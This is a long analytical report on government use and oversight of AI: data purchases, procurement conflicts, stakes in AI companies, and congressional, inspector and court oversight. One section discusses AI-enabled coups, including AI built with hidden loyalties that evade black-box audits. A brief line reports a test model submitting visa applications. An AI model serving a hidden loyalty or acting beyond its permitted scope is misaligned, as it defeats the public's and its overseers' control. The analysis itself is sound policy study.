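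Outsiders know a little more about intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data than about purchases by the police. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, writes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on commercial data in September 2026, with figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. He wants Congress to require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

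### What AI adds to purchased data

Location records usually don't include names, but they are easy to link to people. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 1.5 million phone users and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of them. A phone's owner probably lives at the address where it spends every night and works at the one where it spends every weekday.

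AI can make such connections for every phone in a database and combine the results with other data the government has bought. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data, that the Coast Guard has bought a tool for analysing social media, and that Maven's sources now include phone locations. A language model could process a person's posts alongside a record of their movements and infer that they may be ill, religious or planning to attend a protest. The government would then have sensitive information that it had not bought from a broker.

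AI also makes it easier to search for suspects nobody has yet named, which can produce many mistakes. Suppose a model searches a million phone users for 100 dangerous people. It flags 99 of them, but also 1% of everyone else, or 9,999 innocent people. About 99% of the people it flags are therefore innocent. Humans can check the results, but that takes about 10,000 checks, each of which may involve a closer look at a stranger's life.

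Safeguards designed for human analysts may not work as well for AI agents. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it kept American location data separate and had let staff search it five times in two and a half years. Requiring permission for each search limits surveillance when a person runs the search and reads the results, but it does so much less if a single permission lets an AI agent watch the data continuously.

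### The telephone companies after 2001

After the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to collect some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the usual court orders. The agency also gathered call records in bulk. It needed the telephone companies' help because they owned the cables and the records. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, later described equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic and sent it to a secret room. Qwest, another large telephone company, refused to provide call records, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive.

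The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and customers sued the companies. In 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the leading case, which claimed that AT&T had acted as the government's agent. In July 2008 Congress passed a law requiring courts to dismiss such a lawsuit if the attorney general certified, with enough evidence, that the company had received a written request for help against terrorism. The request had to state that the president had authorised the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful, but that determination did not have to be correct.

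The Senate intelligence committee had supported immunity because the companies had relied on official assurances and might refuse to help in a future emergency. An older statute already protected companies that had the right certificate from the attorney general, but government secrecy prevented them from showing a court the letters they had received. That secrecy was a good reason to let a judge read the letters in private, but a weaker reason to end the lawsuits. The Senate voted down a proposal to make the government the defendant in the companies' place.

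The committee also disclosed that the letter for one period of less than 60 days cited the White House counsel's view that the programme was lawful, instead of the attorney general's. Justice Department leaders had refused to approve the programme in March 2004. A company that received this letter had some reason to ask why it no longer cited the attorney general.

An appeals court upheld the immunity Congress had given the companies in 2011 and noted that customers could still sue the government. The main lawsuit against the government ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been lawful, because secrecy left the customers without enough public evidence to prove that the agency had collected their communications.

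An AI company working under an "any lawful use" clause is in a similar position. It may have only an official's word that a secret programme is legal, and the 2008 law gives it some reason to hope that Congress would protect it if the official was wrong.

### Work that only officials may do

US law also bars companies from performing inherently governmental functions, which are so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The procurement rules list examples, including commanding military forces, directing intelligence operations and deciding an agency's policy. Contractors may still gather information, offer advice and develop options for officials.

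A model that ranks targets or drafts an intelligence assessment seems to do the permitted kind of work if an official approves the result, although formal approval is not always enough. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office warned that a contractor's work can be so extensive, or so close to a finished product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. The letter was about contractors' staff, and a supplier could reply that its software is only a tool that government employees use. Crawford and Schultz's distinction helps here too, because a tool that supplies the judgement can displace an official's decision as thoroughly as a consultant can.

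Suppose a model ranks 200 possible targets and one officer reviews them all in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. If the officer can see the evidence, has time to investigate doubtful cases and sometimes rejects a high-ranking target, the ranking serves as advice. If the officer can only confirm that each entry is complete, the approval is a formality and the targets are in effect chosen by the model's ranking. A lack of rejections suggests that the review is a formality but doesn't prove it, since an officer might approve everything because the model is very good.

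Intelligence assessments are further from the line in one respect, because they inform decisions without ordering anything. Contractors already help write them. But the person who approves a model's draft can check its sentences more easily than they can notice a report the model left out. The draft may also state how confident the agency is in its conclusion, which is often the most important judgement in the document. Even if a model wrote every sentence, an analyst who read the main sources and set the confidence level has made the assessment, but one who only corrected the wording has not.

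The supplier's role also depends on who chose the criteria for selecting targets. Officers might rank missile launchers above supply depots and decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable, then have a model apply those choices. If a company's engineer sets these priorities while tuning the system, the company is helping to decide military policy before an officer sees any targets. Approving the targets one by one would not return that decision to the government, because the officer may not know that anyone made it.

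## When the state is customer, regulator and shareholder

Keeping certain decisions for officials protects the public only if those officials are free to decide on the merits. The US government buys models from a few AI companies, can review those models before release under Executive Order 14409, takes the companies' advice on policy, and in 2026 considered owning part of them.

A conflict of roles arises when a person or body has two legitimate roles towards the same company, and doing one well gives them a reason to do the other badly. This differs from corruption, in which someone misuses a public position for private gain, and from ordinary lobbying, in which a company tries from outside to persuade an official. Someone with a conflict of roles may take no money, meet no lobbyist and sincerely want to serve the public in both roles. Ethics law therefore mostly doesn't address this problem.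 The main federal statute bars officials from working on matters in which they, their close family or their outside employers have a financial interest, but it doesn't cover conflicts between an agency's own public duties.

The Atomic Energy Commission is the classic example. From 1954 it had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics argued that it neglected safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

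A government that depends on a supplier it also regulates has a reason to regulate gently, because a strict ruling could take away a tool its own staff need. If it can easily buy elsewhere, it can use contracts to punish conduct that no rule forbids. When President Trump quarrelled with Elon Musk in June 2025, he threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies, but The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them vital to the Defense Department and NASA. Anthropic was easier to replace, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms.

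It is harder to prove that dependence has made a regulator too lenient, because officials who decide not to act seldom record why. Most of the evidence on AI companies shows that the roles overlap, and much less of it shows what the overlap has caused.

### Advice from the suppliers

The four agreements of July 2025 made AI companies the department's advisers as well as its suppliers. The contract documents obtained by The Intercept provide for companies to comment on the department's AI strategy and brief it on how frontier AI is likely to develop. Google was to teach seminars on "responsible AI" and tell the department how adversaries use the technology. All four companies also agreed to "risk forecasting", which includes predicting the dangers of their own future products.

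The contracts' stated reason for this is that the companies can help the department "avoid strategic surprise". That is sensible, since nobody outside a company knows much about a model it has not released. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the arrangement is a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The department will probably buy more from them if it fears losing such a race.

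Both arguments are persuasive because they concern different parts of a forecast. A developer is the best source on what its next model can do, but a poor judge of which dangers should worry the department most. The clauses would do the most harm if officials had nobody else to ask.

The department may also give the companies its plans for adopting AI and data sets for testing models on military tasks. A company that has seen the test data can train its model to do well on it, even by accident, so the department then needs tests that no supplier has seen. The plans could give the four companies an advantage over rivals in the next competition.

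Ordinary procurement rules treat these as "organisational conflicts of interest". They generally stop a contractor from competing to meet a specification it wrote, and they require safeguards before a contractor evaluates its own product. The rules do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements. The department could have negotiated similar safeguards, but the redactions make it hard to tell whether it did.

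Some individuals have two roles as well. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab

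Defence officials said they would keep the four away from projects that could benefit them or their companies financially. Three days after the ceremony, the department announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement. Nobody has shown any connection, and the negotiations must have begun well before. But keeping an executive away from particular contracts does not remove the conflict of interest, because an officer who persuades the Army that it needs more AI helps every AI supplier, including his own employer.

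Detachment 201 has a precedent from the Second World War. William Knudsen resigned as president of General Motors in 1940 to organise arms production, and the Army made him a lieutenant general in 1942. Unlike Knudsen, the officers of Detachment 201 kept their company jobs.

### Where else could the expertise come from?

The case for using company experts is that the government has few alternatives. Hardly anyone outside the companies has trained a frontier model, and academics usually lack the computing power. If officials excluded everyone with a financial interest, they might ban something harmless or miss something dangerous.

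Governments have long dealt with this by choosing advisers from different backgrounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) announced a science council of up to 24 people from industry, academia and government. Its members include Jensen Huang, Lisa Su and Mark Zuckerberg, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*. Huang and Su run the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, and Zuckerberg runs Meta, which develops its own models. The mix of members matters more than any one executive's presence, since academics can challenge a company's claims if they get enough information.

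Huang can probably explain the supply of AI chips better than any official. He is much less suited to advise on whether the country should build AI more slowly, because Nvidia would then sell fewer chips. A government can ask company experts what is technically possible but let others decide how much risk to accept and how much to spend.

### The Clayton task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

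The task force is supposed to keep America ahead in AI and also protect the interests of all Americans. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double mandate. The task force's leaders also have other roles. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that use AI, Michael's department is one of the industry's most important customers, and Ferguson's commission can investigate and sue AI companies.

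The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science council (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", so Zuckerberg could help advise on controls that would apply to Meta.

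Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the department and wrote the memo that justified blacklisting the company. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), he will now build the system AI companies will use to warn the government about security breaches, jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards) and similar problems. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

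The department needs early warning of faults in the models it uses, but a company that reports one through this system may be telling an official who can influence whether it keeps its contracts. That gives the company a reason to delay the report or describe the fault as minor. Aviation regulators had the same problem in the 1970s, when pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which does not license pilots, has collected confidential safety reports instead. An AI reporting system could use a similar intermediary and still send urgent warnings to the department.

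The leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Yet they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. The accord that Trump signed with AI executives in September is voluntary, though he has called it "morally binding". Without a published standard for what counts as late, a company cannot be sure when it has to report or what will happen if it doesn't. Officials can already penalize companies through their contracts, among other means.

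The task force has had a fairly good start by other measures. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton has received mostly positive reviews in Washington. The task force is trying to use existing law to make companies behave responsibly, and Trump said that it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. A capable chairman may manage the conflicts well, but his successor will inherit the same combination of roles.

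### Government stakes in AI companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed that his administration was considering taking stakes in leading AI companies. He described a plan in which "pieces could be given to the American public". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay a dividend to American households.

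Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% stake that same week. Trump said he and Sanders were not so far apart on the economics. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects Trump's interest to growing hostility towards AI companies among his supporters.

Trump was still pursuing the idea on 22 June, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from early July that Altman was suggesting each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a public fund. The proposal was still under discussion then, and no company appears to have handed over any shares since.

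A 5% stake would bring each household little money. If the leading AI companies were together worth $3 trillion, the government's shares would be worth $150 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, it would distribute $6 billion, or about $46 for each of America's roughly 130 million households.

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that a stake raises questions about regulatory conflicts. A strict safety rule could lower the value of the government's own shares. This worry is easy to exaggerate, because the government already collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. Owning 5% of what remains would raise its share of the profits by only about four percentage points.

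The greater danger is favouritism. The tax applies to every profitable company, but the fund would own shares in only a few, which would give the government a financial reason to prefer those companies to a start-up or a developer of open models. Voters who received the dividend might also oppose rules that threatened it, though probably not very strongly, because the dividend would be only $46.

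Owning a stake in a supplier can also weaken the government's position as a customer. In July 2025 the Department of Defense agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output. The department had good reason to want a supplier outside China, but bargaining for lower prices now reduces the value of its own shares.

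These problems are manageable if different public bodies hold the different roles. In Norway, where the state owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, one ministry manages the shares and a separate authority supervises safety. In the United States, by contrast, the Commerce Department, which also contains the unit that tests frontier models, agreed in May 2026 to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in return for shares. If it also took shares in AI companies, it would be testing products in which it had a financial interest.

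### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Some researchers worry about what a government or company might do if it stopped respecting the law. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They are concerned with future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

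1. A few executives or officials could get exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.
2. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI that obeys one leader could replace many of them.
3. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, so that the systems appear to serve the public but actually serve that person.
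4. A small group could therefore seize power, even in an established democracy.

The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson says that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so a president could not count on their help in a coup. A robot army might not have that loyalty. Davidson thinks current law might allow the military to program robots to obey the president alone, although that would go against the purpose of the Constitution.

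A president could openly demand that military AI follow the commander-in-chief, so hidden loyalties are more useful to someone without that authority, such as a company executive. Some experimental evidence suggests that they would be hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built models with hidden loyalties, and auditors without access to the models' inner workings seldom detected them, although checking the training data worked well.

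Secret partnerships do not strengthen every premise equally.

| Premise | How a secret partnership could strengthen it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | Officials and a few chosen partners can use a model before others, and the public may not know who they are | Early government access lasts at most 30 days, and several companies make competitive models |
| Less need for cooperation | Outsiders may not notice that software has replaced people who could have refused | Frontier models still depend on people to carry out most military action |
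| Hidden loyalties | Few independent experts can examine a model adapted for classified work | The government can test the model, and cleared staff may notice odd behaviour |

Secrecy probably matters most for hidden loyalties, because it limits who may look for them. It has less effect on the need for people's cooperation, which falls as the military automates its work, whether or not anyone knows. But if the public did not know how far the automation had gone, it would have little chance to object in time.

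This makes the dispute over "minimal refusal rates" more widely important. A soldier must refuse a clearly unlawful order, such as firing on peaceful protesters. If software takes over the soldier's work, somebody has to decide whether it will refuse such orders too, and an "any lawful use" clause does not settle that.

A leader who relies on AI could also become vulnerable to the companies that supply it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could undermine civilian control of the state, argues that AI increases a government's power while making its leaders dependent on these companies. Governments have traditionally protected themselves from coups by dividing armed force among rival organisations. Buying AI from several companies could offer similar protection, but the paper argues that it helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Eight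 suppliers would give little protection if all their models ran on one company's cloud.

### How convincing is the coup argument?

Daniel Filan, interviewing Davidson, pointed out that countries already buy fighter planes from private companies, and asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever used its weapons for a coup. Davidson knew of no case. He said that arms makers need soldiers to operate their weapons and would have to conspire with competing suppliers. He argued that AI could remove both obstacles, because autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers and one company might come to dominate frontier AI.

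Davidson's answer works only if both changes happen, and by late 2026 neither had gone nearly far enough. The Department of Defense had agreements with several model developers, but its forces still consisted mostly of people. Davidson calls a corporate coup more speculative than a coup by a head of state, because corporate coups have so few precedents.

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by Hadshar for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sets out further objections. AI may never become capable enough to give anyone a decisive advantage. Voters, courts and powerful people would have strong reasons to resist. People planning a coup might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them. These are good reasons to doubt that a coup is likely, but secrecy weakens most of them by making it harder for people to see what is happening.

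Another objection is that concentrated power could reduce other dangers. A single developer would have no rivals to race against, and fewer people could misuse the most dangerous models. Hadshar replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same dangers without giving anyone so much power. This is a good reply, but it assumes governments can agree on such measures in time.

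The objection most relevant to government partnerships is that preventing one kind of coup could make another easier. Hadshar accepts that stricter government oversight of AI companies could help officials seize power themselves. If the Pentagon ran a reporting system, for example, one department would learn the weaknesses of every major developer. Sharing the reports with an independent body would reduce this risk, but it would give more people information they could leak to hackers.

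One could also argue that coups are the wrong thing to worry about. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that democracies today more often decline because elected leaders gradually expand their own power. Davidson could accept much of this, since his scenario for a head of state is fairly gradual. But if this argument is right, the danger would begin well before anyone had a robot army, because a leader could use ordinary AI to watch opponents and replace reluctant civil servants. Each step might be legal when taken.

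Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI-enabled coup. The argument is more useful for assessing a particular system, by asking who would have to cooperate if an official ordered its use against the government's peaceful opponents, and whether they could refuse. When the system runs on a classified network, people outside the partnership often cannot answer either question.

### A national AI project

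Full public ownership would remove some conflicts. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop highly capable AI. Officials running such a programme would not depend on a supplier's goodwill. The Constitution would apply directly to the laboratory's actions, and the government could not withhold the laboratory's records as a company's trade secrets.

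Under public ownership, the government would still have to check its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission was a public agency, but it misled people downwind of its nuclear weapons tests in Nevada by assuring them that they were safe. Davidson writes that if a single AI project supplied all of a country's military systems, it would be a "single point of failure".

A national project would also remove companies that can refuse the government's demands. Much of what the public knows about Claude's use on classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit, which forced the government to answer in court. The director of a national laboratory could resign in protest, but would have no business to defend and no income from other customers. Several public laboratories under different departments would be safer than one, although they might still have to obey the same president.

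### Companies' legal duties in China

China has extensive power over AI companies without owning most of them outright. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep what they learn about it secret. Its 2021 Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies need data for an investigation. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend, and the intelligence law also requires agencies to respect people's rights. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company has little chance of defeating an important demand.

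The Chinese state can also gain influence through very small stakes. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of one of the main Chinese subsidiaries of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to control, and a 5% American stake without a vote could give the government less influence than a 1% stake with a board seat.

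American agencies can force companies to help them too. In 2008 Yahoo challenged an order to hand over foreign users' communications, and the government asked for a fine of $250,000 a day if the company did not comply. Yahoo lost in a secret court, and the public learned about the threatened fine only in 2014. Still, Yahoo was able to put its objections to independent judges, who later released many of the documents from the case.

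Chinese citizens can be fairly sure who has the final say over a company, perhaps surer than Americans can be about their own government's suppliers, but knowing this does not help them question the decisions made. Accountability also requires a forum independent of the people it judges, and a government does not create one by taking over its suppliers. A takeover may even remove a source of evidence, because courts sometimes learn of a government order only because a company was free to refuse it.

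## What legislators, inspectors, judges and whistleblowers can see

Legislators, inspectors, auditors and judges can read at least some classified material. A defender of secrecy can therefore argue that citizens may not need to see a secret programme themselves, because people they trust can see it for them and will act if something goes wrong.

Most people accept this arrangement for submarine designs and the names of spies. But it produces accountability in Bovens's sense only if the public's representatives have four things:

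- access to the facts, including those that a company holds
- enough expertise to understand them
- independence from the people they are checking
- power to impose consequences, or to report to someone who has that power

The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records shows that legislators need more than access to secret information to oversee a programme. Officials had briefed the intelligence committees in Congress for years before Edward Snowden exposed the collection. Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member, knew that James Clapper's public denial in 2013 was false, but secrecy rules kept him from correcting it. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

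Voters had never heard of the programme, so they could not judge their representatives for supporting it. This weakens the argument that representation worked as it should because the committees knew about the programme and most of their members supported it.

The table applies the four tests to the main US bodies and adds whether each can reach the company as well as the agency.

| Body | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power | Reach over the company |
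|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and armed services committees | Broad in law, but they depend on what officials volunteer | Small staffs with many other subjects | Members answer to voters, and also to their parties | Money, legislation, subpoenas | Yes, by subpoena |
| Inspectors general | Broad, though some agency heads can stop an inquiry | Auditors and investigators | The president can remove them | Reports, and referrals to prosecutors | Yes, by subpoena |
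| Government Accountability Office | Good on spending, weaker on intelligence | Strong on contracts and technology | Works for Congress | Recommendations | Records, where a law or contract allows it |
| The department's operational testing office | The major systems it oversees | Strong, but with half its former staff | Inside the department, with a duty to report to Congress | Can hold up full production of a weapon | Mostly through the programme that buys the system |
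| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes | Mainly legal | The president has fired members | Advice | Only if the attorney general agrees to issue a subpoena |
| Courts | What the parties can put in evidence | General, with outside experts | Federal judges serve for life | Binding orders and damages | Yes |

### Committees in Congress

The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The armed services committees receive yearly reports on special access programmes, classified programmes with extra restrictions. The secretary of defense can choose to report on the most sensitive ones to only a few senior members. The committees can subpoena a company's documents and executives, so they could question both OpenAI and the defense department about the same contract.

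In practice they see less than this suggests. Toh and Ayoub write that Congress often lacks even basic information about which AI systems the military is adopting and how well they work. In May 2026 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved a bill that would require the director of national intelligence to identify the AI tools that agencies use in lethal targeting, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee probably included this requirement because it still lacked a full account of those tools nearly three months after the first strikes on Iran.

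The committees also divide oversight between them. In the same report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expressed concern that barriers between secret military and secret intelligence programmes impede oversight. The committee was writing about space, but Maven is split in a similar way. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over most of Maven's work on satellite and drone images, while military commands use the Maven Smart System to plan operations. One committee might therefore learn how a model labels a building without learning what a commander did with the label.

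Even a member with full access may be unable to start a discussion. When the Senate committee met on 20 May, Wyden wanted to amend the bill's classified annex because of intelligence activities that troubled him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed a deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling nine to eight, along party lines. Wyden said he had submitted the amendments five days before the meeting and could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member.

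Outsiders cannot judge who was right because the activities, which may have nothing to do with AI, are secret. The committee then approved the bill 14 to 3, so most Democrats were satisfied enough to support it. Still, a cleared senator had a serious objection that he could not get his colleagues to debate, and he could not explain it to his constituents.

The bill would also end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so senators would lose the chance to question them in public before they take office. If intelligence agencies buy models for "any lawful use", these lawyers will help decide what that phrase allows.

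A lack of expertise also weakens legislative oversight. Few legislators have built or tested an AI system, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so committees often have to ask the companies to explain the technology. Committees also want agencies to use it. ExecutiveGov reported in July that the House Intelligence Committee's bill would expand oversight and greatly increase funding for access to frontier models.

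Congress can use its power over money to get information from the department. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the department handed over videos of American strikes on boats and some overdue documents. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the department. But this frustration has not always produced results. In late November the department still had not published the Minab report.

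### Inspectors, auditors and testers

The Department of Defense's inspector general can examine the department's records and subpoena documents and testimony from companies. After a mistaken strike, the inspector general could in principle compare the military's logs with the developer's record of similar errors, which few other investigators could do. The secretary of defense can stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then tell Congress.

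The inspectors general's greater weakness is their lack of independence. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them at once, including the one at the Department of Defense. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The Senate has since filled some oversight posts. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that several people confirmed in August were to lead agencies that the administration had shrunk or otherwise weakened.

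Inspectors general also cannot punish anyone. In December 2025 the department's inspector general reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by using his own phone and the messaging app Signal to send details of upcoming strikes in Yemen. Hegseth, who had declined to be interviewed, called the findings a "total exoneration" and kept his job.

The president has less power over the Government Accountability Office (GAO) because it belongs to Congress. But the president does nominate its head, and Gene Dodaro's 15-year term in that job ended in December 2025. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It has more influence in that area when a committee asks for its help. For example, the Senate committee's August report directs GAO to audit how intelligence agencies help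 vet Chinese students and researchers who apply for visas. A committee could order a similar audit of the models used in targeting.

Congress created the Defense Department's operational testing office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible, since the services run tests too. But the office now has about half the staff, and AI models that change every few weeks need testing more often than tanks do.

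The office's main power is also poorly suited to AI. A major weapon generally cannot enter full production until the office has reported on it to Congress, but a model has no production line, and a new version can reach every user on the same day. Another rule bars a contractor's employees from these tests, except to the extent that the department plans to use those employees in combat, so an embedded engineer who will support a model in war could help test it.

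The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the annual defence bill, has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five seats, reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises Congress and the president. It could examine a model that searches Americans' messages for terrorists, but not one that chooses military targets in a war unrelated to terrorism.

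In January 2025 Trump fired the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025) records that this left one Republican, too few members for the quorum the board needs to make formal decisions. Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Felten is a computer scientist, so the board also lost technical expertise that few oversight bodies have.

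Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour in May 2025. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as warning that the board would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order while the government appealed. A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 then weakened the members' position. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes the ruling as holding that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies.

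The appeal was still open in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the members. Supporters of the Supreme Court's ruling have a democratic argument, since voters choose the president but not board members. That argument is more persuasive for an agency that makes policy than for a board whose job is to tell Congress when the president's agencies break the rules.

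### Courts and the state secrets privilege

Judges have independence and power that most other overseers lack, and they can order both companies and agencies to produce evidence. But someone has to bring a case first, and the government can ask the court to exclude evidence by arguing that disclosing it would endanger national security.

The Supreme Court recognised this state secrets privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilian engineers who died in the crash of a B-29 bomber. The Air Force had refused to hand over its accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed nothing about the secret equipment on board.

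*Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) shows how the state secrets privilege can protect a private company. Five men said the CIA had secretly flown them to places where interrogators tortured them. They sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights and arranged fuel and landing permits. The government was not a defendant, but it intervened and asked the court to dismiss the case before Jeppesen had answered the complaint.

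A federal appeals court agreed by six votes to five. The majority assumed that the men, who had already gathered a great deal of public evidence, might be able to make their initial case from such evidence. But it saw no safe way to hold a trial, because Jeppesen would be entitled to defend itself and any defence would risk revealing whether and how it had worked with the CIA. The dissenting judges would have let the case begin and excluded secret evidence piece by piece. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

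A lawsuit over a secret AI system could end the same way. Suppose a family accuses a developer of supplying a model that misidentified their house as a weapons store. Public evidence might show that the military used the model. But to defend itself, the developer might need classified records to show that the error came from a government database or that an officer ignored a warning. Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, but the developer would benefit if it did. The family might then lose without a judge deciding whether the model was faulty.

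Some lawsuits against contractors proceed despite the privilege. In 2015 former CIA prisoners and a dead prisoner's family sued James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, psychologists who had designed the agency's interrogation methods. The government did not try to have the lawsuit dismissed, and the parties settled in 2017, shortly before trial. The Senate Intelligence Committee had already made many of the facts public in a 2014 summary of its investigation. Congress can therefore help the courts by publishing what it learns, although this may happen years after the harm.

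### Britain's committee, commissioners and tribunal

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is weaker than its American counterparts. Its nine members come from both houses, but the prime minister must nominate them. Ministers can withhold sensitive information, and the committee cannot compel a company to give evidence. The prime minister can also delay its reports. Boris Johnson received its report on Russia in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after the December election.

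Britain has stronger oversight of surveillance. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve a minister's warrant to intercept messages or hold a large set of personal data. The commissioners' inspectors visit the agencies, and a technology panel advises the commissioners. Telecommunications companies that carry out warrants must give the commissioners the information they need. That duty may not cover a company that only sells an agency a model.

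People who think an agency has spied on them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can hear secret evidence and award compensation. Unusually, the tribunal can assume that the alleged facts are true and decide whether the conduct would be lawful, without making the government confirm anything. In 2015 it ruled that Britain's access to communications collected by the NSA had been unlawful until the government disclosed some of the rules. Most complainants never learn whether anyone watched them, but unlike the plaintiffs in *Jeppesen*, they get a judge's answer to a legal question.

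Ordinary British courts also have a partial remedy for the problem in *Jeppesen*. Since 2013, judges in civil cases have been able to hear secret evidence in closed session, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the interests of the excluded party. The lawyer generally cannot discuss the evidence with that party, which makes it hard to rebut. This is unfair to someone who could have won an open trial, but it at least provides a hearing in cases that would otherwise be dismissed.

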